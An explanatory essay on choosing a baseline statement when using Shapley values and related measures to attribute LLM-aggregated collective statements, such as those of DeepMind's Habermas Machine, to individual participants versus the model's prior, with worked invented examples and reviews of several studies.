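# Choosing the baseline statement when attributing a collective text to its contributors

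## What a baseline statement is and how it enters the calculation

A collective statement is a single text that expresses the views of a group. Committees and juries write their own, but in several research projects people now submit their opinions separately and a large language model turns them into one statement. That statement depends on the opinions, the question, the instructions, and the model's prior, which is what the model tends to write on a question before it is given any participant's opinion. To separate these influences, researchers need to compare the final statement with a baseline statement, a text that represents the case in which no participant contributed. They can produce the baseline in several ways, and their choice changes how much credit the participants get, sometimes substantially.

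### From opinions to a statement

The aggregator is the model together with its instructions. A simple and well-documented one appears in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). People in groups of four or five each had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a political question, such as whether the government should subsidize house prices. A program pasted their opinions into a template for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The template starts with a short passage about a citizens' jury that had to find consensus opinions on a range of questions, followed by the question and the participants' opinions. It ends with a line introducing the view that the jury reached after a good debate. The model continues the text from there, and its continuation is the collective statement.

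The researchers chose the opening passage to "elicit a prior" based on the reports of citizens' juries, so the prompt pushes the model towards a certain kind of text before the first opinion appears. They also tried a template without that passage and found that the model learned less efficiently and less reliably from it.

In their work on *Habermolt*, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) showed how much instructions alone can change a group's statement. In one comparison, they gave a single model the opinions from ten deliberations and varied only a clause in its instructions. In one version they requested a position that the majority would actively endorse, and in another they requested the most specific and concrete position the majority supported, with named mechanisms and institutions. Two other models then rated how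 actionable the statements were from 1 to 5. With the second version, the average rose from 1.8 to 3.9 with one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 with the other. A participant who finds a deadline or a named agency in the group's statement therefore cannot infer that somebody in the group wanted one.

### Why resemblance is not enough

The obvious way to find out where a statement came from is to compare it with the contributors' opinions. The house-price question in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* shows how much this comparison can reveal. Of the five people who answered, four supported subsidies, some with conditions, and one opposed them. The fine-tuned model wrote a sentence in favour of subsidies and then copied the third participant's opinion almost word for word, including a first-person remark about not wanting a handout to the idle.

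Nearly all of the statement appears to come from the third participant's text. But the second participant also wanted subsidies only for people in work, so that condition might have survived without the third participant's text. A model asked about housing subsidies without seeing any of the opinions might also have proposed eligibility rules. Chinchilla without fine-tuning, given the same five opinions, returned only that the government should not subsidize house prices, a view held by one of the five participants. That view may have come from the participant's opinion or from a bias the model already had, and we can't tell which by comparing the texts.

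*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a design for deliberation systems in which a participant could ask "what did my contribution influence?" and challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Since similar wording need not mean that one text caused the other, the design includes "knockout regeneration", which means removing a contribution, generating the clause again, and seeing what changes. The paper offers this design as a blueprint for testing and reports no results, but it is right to treat influence as the difference between the output with the contribution and the output without it.

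The "without" case is easy to set up for a single participant, because the other participants' opinions are still there. Measuring how much all the participants contributed together is harder, because it requires removing every opinion and deciding what to give the model instead.

### Scores and coalitions

Let N be the set of all n participants. A coalition S is any subset of them. For each coalition, the aggregator writes a statement from the opinions of its members only, and the score v(S) is a number for how close that statement comes to the final one, which the aggregator wrote from all n opinions. (Models rarely write the same text twice, so in practice v(S) is an average over several runs.)

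*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses this construction to find which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer. It compares each partial output with the full one by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Counting shared claims serves the same purpose and is easier to follow by hand.

The following example is invented. Three participants, A, B and C, submit opinions, and the final statement makes ten distinct claims. The score counts how many of those ten a coalition's statement also makes:

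| Opinions given to the aggregator | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 5 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 8 |
| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

The score for no opinions at all, v(∅), is missing from the table, and most of what follows depends on it.

A statement from B alone might make a dozen further claims that did not reach the final text, but these do not affect the score. A high score also does not mean that the statement is good or that anyone agrees with it.

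### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

The leave-one-out effect of participant i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the drop in the score when only their opinion is removed from the full set. For A it is 10 − 6 = 4, and for B and C it is 10 − 8 = 2. This is the numerical form of Zaghouani's knockout, and it needs only one extra run of the aggregator per participant.

The three effects add up to 8, although the final statement has ten claims. Leave-one-out effects have no fixed total. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which two inputs score 1 together and 0 in every other case. Removing either input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2, which is more than the joint score of 1.

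Duplication produces the opposite error. If two participants make the same point, the statement keeps it when either of them leaves, so both get zero for it. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes, for a different purpose, a market where each trader owns either one left glove or one right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right ones, the market loses nothing if either owner of a right glove leaves, so both would get zero even though every pair needs a right glove. Shapley's method gives each of them about 17 cents and the owner of the left glove about 67.

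The method works by building up the group one player at a time in random order. Each player's credit is the amount by which they raise the score on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. Three participants can arrive in six orders. If v(∅) is 0 for the moment, the invented example gives these amounts:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
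| B, A, C | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 4.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

B contributes five of the claims when it is added first but only one when it is added after C, because the two opinions lead the aggregator to much the same text.

The usual formula collects the orders by who was already present when participant i arrived:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

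The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of people in S, and φᵢ is the Shapley value of participant i. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the bracket with the factorials is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three participants, the empty coalition gets a weight of 1/3, each single other participant 1/6, and the pair of others 1/3. So A's credit is 6/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 + 4/3 = 4.33, as in the table.

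Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Symmetry gives equal credit to participants who make the same difference to every coalition, as B and C do here. The null player condition, which later authors usually list separately, gives zero to anyone who never makes a difference. Additivity means that when a score is the sum of two other scores, the credits are sums too. This is useful for statements because a count of ten claims is a sum of ten yes-or-no scores, so each person's credit is the sum of their credits for the individual claims. So a claim that the aggregator makes regardless of whose opinions it has, including nobody's, earns no credit for anyone, even a participant who wrote that exact claim.

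The remaining condition, efficiency, is that the values sum to v(N) − v(∅). *SAVOIR* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among the utterances in a conversation, states it in this general form. In any single order, the first arrival adds v(first) − v(∅), the second adds v(first two) − v(first), and so on up to v(N). Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only v(N) − v(∅) remains. In the order B, A, C, for example, the sum is (5 − v(∅)) + (8 − 5) + (10 − 8) = 10 − v(∅). Since the total is the same in every order, the averages also sum to it.

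### Changing the score of the baseline alone

Classical game theory can set v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, to zero without difficulty. *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) lists v(∅) = 0 among the standard assumptions, and in a market for gloves it is nearly self-evident, since a market without traders sells no pairs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work, and zero is again the natural value when nobody comes.

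A language model, by contrast, will write a statement on house prices without input from any participant, and some of its claims will probably coincide with those in the final text. Naudot and colleagues similarly note that an empty string is still a valid prompt, so they run the model on it and measure the output. That output is a baseline statement, and v(∅) is its score.

The empty string is only one possible baseline. An empty-input baseline is the statement the model writes when given the aggregator's usual prompt with the opinion slots blank. With the template from the 2022 experiments, the prompt would still mention a jury, a question and a good debate, but it would contain no opinions. The model may fall back on its prior, or it may write something odd about the missing material. A generic-prompt baseline is the statement the model writes by default when asked the question alone,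 without the scenario or any mention of participants' opinions.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the empty-input baseline makes one of the ten claims and the generic-prompt baseline makes four. The scores of all other coalitions stay the same.

| Source of v(∅) | v(∅) | A | B | C | Sum of credits | Baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 4.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 10 | 0% |
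| Empty-input baseline | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 10% |
| Generic-prompt baseline | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 40% |

The baseline share is v(∅) divided by v(N), the fraction of the final score that the baseline statement reaches by itself and that is credited to no participant. It rises from 0 to 40% even though the participants' words and the final statement stay the same.

In the table, raising v(∅) from 0 to 4 lowers the Shapley values of A, B and C by the same amount, 1.33 each. The drop is equal for all participants in any group because, for each participant i, v(∅) occurs in exactly one term of the formula, the one where S is empty and i arrives first. That term has weight 0! · (n − 1)! / n! = 1/n, since each person comes first in 1/n of the orders, and v(∅) has a minus sign in it. Raising v(∅) by d, with all other scores fixed, therefore lowers every Shapley value by d/n, here 4/3. Two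 participants who were 1.5 claims apart remain 1.5 claims apart, so their order cannot change.

The proportions, however, do change. B's credit falls by 47% and A's by only 31%, so A goes from having about one and a half times B's credit to having exactly twice as much. A's share of what the participants achieved together rises from 43% to 50%, and a reader who saw only those percentages might think A had become more influential, even though A's credit fell by more than one claim.

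A strong enough baseline can make credits negative. If the generic prompt had produced nine of the ten claims, B and C would each receive a credit of −0.17, even though both raise the score whenever they join someone else. The negative credit comes entirely from the orders in which they arrive first. In those orders, the aggregator has only one opinion and writes a statement further from the final one than it would have written with none. The baseline's relative effect does not shrink in larger groups. With a hundred participants and the same final score of 10, raising v(∅) from 0 to 4 lowers each person's credit by only 0.04, but that is 40% of the original average of 0.1.

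The choice of baseline does not change leave-one-out effects. They use only v(N) and the scores of the coalitions with one person missing, and in a group of two or more none of those is v(∅). A, B and C therefore keep their 4, 2 and 2 in every row of the table. Because leave-one-out effects don't use v(∅), they also cannot measure how much of the statement the aggregator would have written anyway.

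Subtracting v(∅) from every score sets v(∅) to zero without changing any credit, because credits are calculated from differences between scores. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when applying the Shapley formula to models that answer questions about images, to see whether the image or the wording of the question determines the answer. It measures each coalition's value relative to the null case of the same example, so that examples with different prompt templates are comparable. In the invented example, subtracting 4 from all eight scores, including v(∅), still gives credits of 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Replacing only v(∅) with 0 gives 4.33, 2.83 and 2.83. Readers can't tell which was done if a report states only that "v(∅) = 0".

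Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also keep the answer instruction and the chat template identical in every coalition, so that differences between scores reflect only the inputs under study. A generic-prompt baseline removes that control. When A is added first, the score rises from 4 to 6, but the aggregator has received different instructions as well as A's opinion, so the gain of two claims is due to both changes together.

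### Changing how absent participants appear

So far, we have represented A's absence from a coalition by shortening the list of opinions. This is a choice, and many models do not allow it. A program that scores loan applications, for example, needs a value in every field, so work on explaining such models replaces each missing value with a substitute. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) write the resulting score as v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}), where the model f receives the real values x for everyone in S and baseline values x′ for everyone else.

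For opinions, this means that each absent participant's slot contains some stand-in text. The baseline therefore affects v(∅), where every slot holds a stand-in, and the value of every partial coalition, where some slots do. It does not affect v(N), because no participant is absent.

In the invented example, suppose the stand-in is a conventional, moderate opinion that happens to resemble A's. The aggregator then gets much of A's content even when A is absent. Let v(B) and v(C) rise from 5 to 7 and v(BC) from 6 to 9, and let v(∅) be 4, the same as with the generic prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that stand-ins for B and C change nothing, so v(A), v(AB) and v(AC) stay at 6, 8 and 8.

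The participants still share six claims, but A's credit is now 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1.33, while B and C have 2.33 each. A had twice as much credit as either of the others with the generic-prompt baseline, and now has the least. A's leave-one-out effect also falls from 4 to 1, because the run "without A" now includes a text that has much of the same effect as A's. Both rankings are calculated correctly. The first compares A's opinion with silence, and the second compares it with a conventional opinion. A's opinion is close to the conventional one, so it makes less difference in the second comparison.

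Chen and colleagues give a starker example, using a simple model that makes a prediction from a person's height, weight and gender, with a baseline value of zero for each. If the data code men as 0, a male subject's gender gets a credit of 0. If the data code men as 1, it gets a credit of −10. The two versions of the model make identical predictions, but the zero baseline, which is supposed to represent an absence of information, means "male" in the first and "female" in the second. They conclude that the choice of baseline heavily influences the credits, and that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

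Opinions have the same problem. A blank is not an opinion any participant would hold, and any actual sentence put in its place will be closer to one participant's opinion than to another's. A random-opinion baseline tries to avoid this by drawing replacements at random from a pool of opinions and averaging the results over many draws. The result then depends on the composition of the pool rather than on any single replacement.

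Researchers justify Shapley values by the proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this uniqueness proof is meaningless as a justification because the methods called Shapley values give very different results. That is perhaps too harsh, since the proof does settle how to divide credit once every v(S) is known, and it rules out leave-one-out effects as a way of dividing a total. But it doesn't determine what the aggregator should receive in place of A's opinion when A is absent, and in the invented example that decision alone moved A from first place to last.

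## Leaving opinions out: DeepMind's 2022 exclusion test

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, the source of the citizens' jury template and the house-price example, describes an early experiment on the influence of individual participants. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind had their model write some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without replacing the missing ones. All five people then rated the statements. The researchers were worried that a model could earn good ratings by writing something sensible that nearly anyone would like, whatever the group had said.

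### How the system wrote and chose its statements

Chinchilla, now an old model, had room in its prompt for only a handful of opinions and needed further training to do the job well. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated as well written. They also trained a reward model to predict how much a person would agree with a proposed statement, given the question and that person's opinion. For each group, the fine-tuned Chinchilla wrote 16 candidate statements, and the system picked the one with the highest average predicted agreement across the group's members. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the same two components in the Habermas Machine, DeepMind's successor system.

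The opinions therefore affect the outcome twice, first in the prompt and then in the choice among the 16 candidates. A participant who contributes no wording to the group's statement can still change it, if their predicted disagreement causes a different candidate to win.

The paper compares this system with three "baseline models": the fine-tuned model without the selection step, Chinchilla with three worked examples in its prompt, and Chinchilla with no examples. In an experiment with 224 people, groups preferred the full system to Chinchilla with examples 79.9% of the time, and to Chinchilla without them 82.0% of the time. The three models are baselines in the usual machine-learning sense of weaker competitors, but they all received the participants' opinions, so none produced the kind of baseline statement that attribution needs. The win rates measure how much the training and selection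 helped, and the part of that gain due to better prose would appear for any group.

### The result

The main evaluation had 530 participants from the UK, in groups of five. After writing their opinions, they rated each statement for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale. They rated everything twice, in different random orders, and the researchers removed participants whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent (31% across all the evaluations).

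The researchers did not tell participants when an opinion was left out. They told participants in the instructions that the algorithm's statements were based on everyone's combined opinions, so people whose opinion was missing had no reason to rate a statement lower out of resentment. The researchers had first left opinions out during training, to give the model practice with different numbers of opinions.

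For every statement written from fewer than five opinions, Bakker and colleagues subtracted the excluded members' median agreement from that of the included members. They did the same for quality.

| Rating | Included minus excluded, in scale points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.73 |
| Quality | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

Because both groups rate the same text, its general appeal cannot produce a gap between their ratings. If everyone gives a bland statement a 6, the difference is zero. The agreement figure is about half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and its interval excludes zero, so the model made some use of the opinions it received.

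The quality ratings guard against another explanation, that included members might be more generous in general, perhaps because they recognise their own phrases and feel flattered. This could easily happen, since Chinchilla nearly copied one participant's views on house prices. Such generosity should raise both ratings, but the quality gap was small and its interval includes zero. The researchers also tested the difference between the two gaps directly, because one gap being statistically significant and the other not doesn't establish that they differ, especially when their intervals overlap slightly. That difference was significant as well (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036).

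The separation works only if people can judge writing apart from opinion. Participants were told to rate quality, defined as the clarity, coherence and justification of the stated position, regardless of how much they agreed with it. The paper concedes that they may still have based their quality ratings on agreement. If they did, some of the measured 0.10 quality gap reflects agreement, so the true gap would be smaller and the argument would still hold.

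The 0.47 gap is also an average over very different situations. On about half of the questions, everyone in the group was on the same side, so a person left out would often find their view in the statement anyway because someone else had expressed it. If exclusion made no difference on those questions, the gap on the others would have to be about 0.93 to give the same average. Bakker and colleagues report only the pooled figure, so the 0.93 is hypothetical, but it shows why a participant with an unusual opinion shouldn't read 0.47 as the value of their own contribution.

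### The comparison is with the rest of the group

Suppose a group has members A, B, C, D and E, and the model writes one statement from the opinions of A, B, C and D and another from those of B, C, D and E. The second statement excludes A's opinion but includes E's in its place, so both statements are based on four opinions.

This makes the test related to the leave-one-out effect, though the calculation is different. The exclusion test compares different people's reactions to a single statement. If the omissions fall evenly across the group, its average amounts to replacing a person's own opinion with another member's. In both cases, the reference text comes from the other members, so it is never a text with no contributors.

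The outcome is different too, because Bakker's participants rated their agreement rather than a statement's closeness to the final text. A person can influence a statement and still dislike it. In an example from the paper's supplement, four people answered whether the government should ban smoking in the home. The third participant wanted smoking banned both in the community and in people's houses, and the other three opposed a ban. The system's statement endorsed a ban in public places but not in the home. The third participant "somewhat disagreed" with it, the lowest rating of the four, although the clause about public places matches half of what they had asked for, whether or not it came from them.

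Single ratings are also noisy. Chinchilla, prompted without examples, wrote a statement against banning smoking in the home, yet all three opponents of a ban somewhat disagreed with it and the one supporter somewhat agreed. Averaging over many groups can reduce this noise, but one person's rating of one statement is weak evidence about whether the model used their opinion.

### What the question alone would have earned

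Bakker and colleagues conclude that their model writes from the specific opinions it receives "rather than producing generically preferred statements". The data show that the model uses those opinions, but the contrast with generic statements is too strong, because a statement can be mostly generic and still lean a little towards the people whose opinions went into it. Bakker and colleagues nearly acknowledge this in their limitations, where they note that the full system also received more "excellent quality" ratings and that its statements may be more generally sensible or well written.

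To settle the matter, the same people would also have had to rate a generic-prompt baseline. The following example shows what those ratings could have added. The gap of 0.47 comes from the study, but the average ratings (5.50 for included members and 5.03 for excluded ones) and the three possible baseline ratings are invented.

| Agreement with the generic-prompt baseline | Gain from other members' opinions | Further gain from having one's own included | Total gain |
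|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 1.53 | 0.47 | 2.00 |
| 5.03 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5.40 | −0.37 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The exclusion test gives the same result in every row. In the first row, the group's opinions matter a great deal, and even members whose opinions were left out get most of the benefit. In the second, an excluded person would have been just as happy with a statement from a model given none of the group's opinions. In the third, other people's opinions move the statement away from what an excluded person would have accepted, and including that person's own opinion does little more than reverse that shift.

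The study's published results don't show which row is closest to the truth. All the statement-writing prompts printed in the supplement have slots for opinions. The supplement includes no condition without opinions and doesn't give the excluded members' agreement as an absolute level. Even that level wouldn't identify the right row, because an excluded member whose ratings averaged 5 might have given the generic-prompt baseline a 3 or a 6.

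The study included one text that wasn't based on anyone's opinion. Before seeing any of the model's statements, participants rated a "position statement", which is the question turned into a declaration, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." On questions that divided the group, 65.6% of the full system's statements were less divisive than this declaration. But the declaration is easy to beat, because it takes one side without giving reasons or conditions, and a language model could probably do better by hedging. It therefore can't stand in for what the system would have written by default.

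Adding the missing condition would have taken little of the participants' time, since they had about a minute to rate each statement. The researchers would have had to withhold the opinions from the reward model as well as the prompt, because using them to choose among 16 candidates would let the group shape its own baseline. The baseline should also come from the fine-tuned model rather than the original Chinchilla. Fine-tuning on statements that earlier participants rated highly changes the model's prior, and probably makes a statement generated from the question alone more appealing to everyone.

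### Later experiments with the missing condition

The test without opinions has become more important with stronger models, because they write a much better default answer than Chinchilla's bare refusal to subsidize house prices. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023, later revised) generated consensus statements for groups of up to twenty using only prompts to GPT-4o, which they describe as more advanced than Chinchilla. They also had 100 people rate five statements about abortion that GPT-4o had written without seeing anyone's responses. They used these ratings to help predict each person's reactions to other statements, not to test a baseline, but the survey shows that collecting human ratings for a baseline is practical.

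Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, compared ways of writing a slate, a set of statements that together represent a population, with each person assigned to one of them. In the topic-only condition, GPT-4o received just the topic and a word limit. In another, it also received a text from every person. The researchers' own system, PROSE, grouped similar people before writing. GPT-4o then scored from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement suited them.

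| Data | Topic only | Topic and everyone's texts | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, balanced ratings | 2.58 | 2.76 | 3.42 |
| Birth control reviews, imbalanced ratings | 2.77 | 3.10 | 3.87 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.15 | 2.75 | 3.39 |
| Suggestions for the city of Bowling Green | 2.54 | 3.06 | 3.54 |

On the obesity data, the model did better without people's texts than with them, as in the third row of the invented example. The topic-only slates reached between 72% and 93% of PROSE's score, or between 61% and 90% if we count from 1, the lowest possible score. Ratings have no natural zero, so a baseline share calculated from them depends on where the scale starts, and gains in points are safer to report. The comparison also favors the topic-only slates, because the researchers assigned people to those statements using the same scores that they later used for evaluation,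 an advantage PROSE didn't have. No human rated the statements, so the figures reflect GPT-4o's estimate of people's preferences.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, came closer to Bakker's task because they used a single statement for a whole group, but their voters were also simulated. They measured how easily a coalition could veto a statement. For example, a coalition of 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The score is the smallest margin that must be added to such thresholds so that no coalition can block the statement, so 0 is best. For a politically mixed population, a GPT model given only the topic scored better on five of six topics than the same model given 20 of the voters' statements. These differences were small, and when the model also received the voters' rankings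 of those statements, it beat the topic-only version on all six topics.

When every voter was conservative, however, the topic-only statement on abortion scored 0.28, worse than the 0.18 of a statement picked at random, while a model with descriptions of the voters scored 0.11. On healthcare, the topic-only statement still did well, at 0.005. The level of agreement with a generic statement therefore depends on how close the group already is to the model's prior on that question. Bakker and colleagues suspected that their own participants, all recruited in the UK through one crowdsourcing platform, were similar enough to inflate agreement. A generic statement could have done quite well in groups like that.

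## The Habermas Machine: majority and minority weights with no baseline term

The Habermas Machine, DeepMind's successor to the system that Bakker and colleagues built, also writes collective statements for small groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also measured how much the majority and the minority in each group had influenced the group's statement. They did this by comparing the texts themselves, whereas the 2022 exclusion test relied on people's ratings.

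As in the 2022 system, a fine-tuned Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements from the group members' opinions, and a reward model predicts how the members will react to them. But it now predicts rankings, which a voting rule called the Schulze method combines to pick a winner. As Chooi and colleagues explain, the system does this four times, and then the members rank the four winners themselves. They write critiques of the top-ranked statement, and the machine uses these to produce revised statements in the same way.

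### How the weights are calculated

The researchers sorted each group's members by whether they had agreed or disagreed with an initial question on the topic. The larger side is the majority and the smaller side the minority. They then converted every opinion and statement into an embedding and projected it onto an axis running from disagreement to agreement, so that each text had a single number for its position. Finally, they modelled the statement's position as a weighted average of the two sides' positions:

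s = (1 − w) · M + w · m

Here s is the position of the statement, M that of the majority's opinions, m that of the minority's, and w the minority's weight.

Ninety-six percent of the statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions. The minority's average weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its average share of the members, and 0.36 in the revised ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, interprets this as fair representation in the first round and some over-weighting of minorities after the critiques.

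These weights describe winning statements, so they combine the effects of the model's writing, the simulated election and the members' own vote. The later paper notes that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. Each weight also applies to the majority or minority as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much an individual member counted.

### Where the model's share goes

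The two weights, w and 1 − w, sum to one, so the calculation assigns all of the model's text to participants, much as setting v(∅) to zero did in the example with A, B and C.

Consider an invented group whose majority is at +1 and whose minority is at −1, with a statement at 0.42. The formula becomes 0.42 = 1 − 2w, so the minority's weight is 0.29. Now suppose that the model's prior also pulled on the text. Let z be the position of the baseline statement and λ its weight, which plays the role of the baseline share:

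s = λ · z + (1 − λ) · [(1 − w) · M + w · m]

In this version, w is the minority's share of the human credit, which is the credit left for participants after subtracting the baseline's share, λ. Suppose λ is 20%. If the baseline statement is at 0, it adds nothing to the position, so the participants' 80% must produce the whole 0.42. Their mixture must then be at 0.42/0.8 = 0.525, which makes w about 0.24. If the baseline is at +1, it supplies 0.20, leaving 0.22 for the participants to produce. Their mixture is then at 0.22/0.8 = 0.275, which makes w about 0.36.

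| Position of the baseline statement | Baseline's weight | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Minority's part of the human credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline term | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| +1 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The statement is at exactly 0.42 in all four rows. If the baseline is at +1, its 20% comes entirely from the majority, because its text matches the majority's on this axis. At −1 the 20% comes entirely from the minority, and at 0 half comes from each. Raising v(∅) alone causes equal losses, but here the loss depends on whose opinions the model's default text resembles.

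Neutral writing can inflate the minority's weight. If the model ignored this group and wrote a balanced text at 0, the original formula would give the minority a weight of 0.50, far more than its share of the members. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 after the critiques could come partly from the same effect. In the invented group, a weight of 0.36 corresponds to a statement at 0.28, which is where the first statement would end up if the revision moved it a third of the way towards a neutral text. It is at least as plausible that the model accommodated the minority's objections to the first statement, but the weights would be the same either way.

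The 96% figure shows that the system rarely wrote anything more extreme than its group's opinions. It is weak evidence of the size of the model's share, because a default text usually falls inside the group's range when the group has members on both sides. With a participants' mixture at 0.42 and a baseline weight of 20%, the baseline would have to exceed 3.3 to push the statement past the majority at +1.

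A single axis also misses much of what a model can add. A deadline or a named agency may be neither for nor against the proposal, so adding one hardly changes the statement's position on the axis. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* makes a related point, calling the embedding measure "imperfect" because common ground often involves new syntheses and framings that go beyond a simple combination of the opinions.

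### Which data could reveal the model's share

One statement gives one equation, which can be solved when there is no baseline term because w is the only unknown. Adding the term introduces two more unknowns, λ and z, and any number of combinations of the three then fit.

Statements from other groups on the same question can narrow them down. The simplest addition would be two unanimous groups, one with every member at +1 and one with every member at −1. Neither group contains a disagreement, so any distance between the members and their statement must come from the model or from noise.

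| Explanation | Statement if all members are at +1 | Statement if all members are at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no share | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 20% share, baseline at 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 20% share, baseline at +1 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Half the difference between the two statements is 1 − λ, and their average is λz. In the last row these are 0.8 and 0.2, so the baseline has a weight of λ = 0.2 and a position of z = +1. The statement from the divided group then gives w.

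Real groups are rarely unanimous, but a regression across many mixed groups could serve the same purpose if it had a separate intercept for each question and let the two weights sum to less than one. The study's data are public, so other researchers could try this for any question that enough groups answered. They would need to account for measurement error in people's positions, which shrinks the estimated weights and makes the model's share look larger than it is.

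*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) applies this approach to groups of AI agents that repeatedly revise a number from 0 to 100 after seeing one another's numbers. Yang models the final average as (1 − κ) times the initial average plus κ times the model's prior, so κ corresponds to λ. Yang starts groups at different averages and regresses the final average on the initial one, which gives a slope of 1 − κ. One test asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water. Groups of Qwen agents ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, a slope of 0, so the prior alone determined their final average. DeepSeek agents stayed at their initial average, with a slope of about 1. When the question was the percentage of water in the human body, the slope for Claude was 0.72, which implies a share of 28% for the prior.

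On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, however, the four models Yang tested averaged the initial opinions almost perfectly. This is some evidence that the Habermas Machine's share could be small on political questions. But Yang's agents only had to return a number. A model writing a paragraph also has to supply reasons, conditions and wording, so its prior has more ways to affect the result.

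Researchers could also measure z separately, by asking the model for its view before it has read any opinions. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) put statements and their negations to six models with an empty context. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.00 on the statement that climate change is an important problem to address and −2.00 on its negation. Dolphin-Mixtral, an open model, scored 1.00 and −1.90, so the strength of its measured prior depended on the phrasing. Defaults like these are common. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models' writing on political issues without instructing them to take a stance. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half of its responses.

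Even if z is known, λ must still be estimated, and it may vary with the group. A model could follow a unanimous group closely and rely more on its prior when people disagree. Yang found a similar shift between settings. Of five models, DeepSeek moved the most in response to a single neighbour's number, but it barely moved in response to a group's written arguments. An estimate of λ from unanimous groups could therefore be wrong for divided ones.

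### The evidence against model bias

Tessler and colleagues checked whether bias in the statements influenced participants. They measured how far the statements leaned towards the agree side and tested whether this predicted shifts in people's opinions. They found no statistically significant relationship (coefficient 0.11, p = 0.152). This is mildly reassuring about perhaps the most serious worry with an AI mediator, that it shifts people's opinions towards its own bias while appearing to summarise them.

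This result is not strong evidence that the effect is zero. If the p-value is two-sided and the usual normal approximation holds, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26, which includes both no effect and an effect more than twice the estimated coefficient. The test also depends on differences between statements, so it would not detect a lean of the same size in every statement.

More importantly for attribution, the test measures how people's opinions changed after they read the text, while the baseline share concerns where the text came from. A model could supply half of a statement's content without changing anyone's mind, perhaps because the members found its additions sensible or didn't care about them. Conversely, a statement taken entirely from one member's opinion could persuade the others.

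### What an average weight means for one group

Even if the model's share were zero, we could infer little about any particular group from an average minority weight of 0.29. Suppose half of a set of five-person groups have one dissenter and the other half have two, so minorities average 30% of the members. A system that gave every minority a weight of 0.30 would over-weight the single dissenters and under-weight the pairs. A system that gave half the minorities a weight of 0.60 and the rest zero would have the same average.

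Chooi and colleagues make this objection to Tessler's result, which they note "only holds on average". They also think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because even a slight majority can override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half of the voters prefer the insult, it wins. Their alternative is the veto condition described earlier. In their simulations on abortion, the Schulze winner needed an average extra margin of 0.0108 to escape every veto, compared with 0.0008 for the winner under a veto-based rule.

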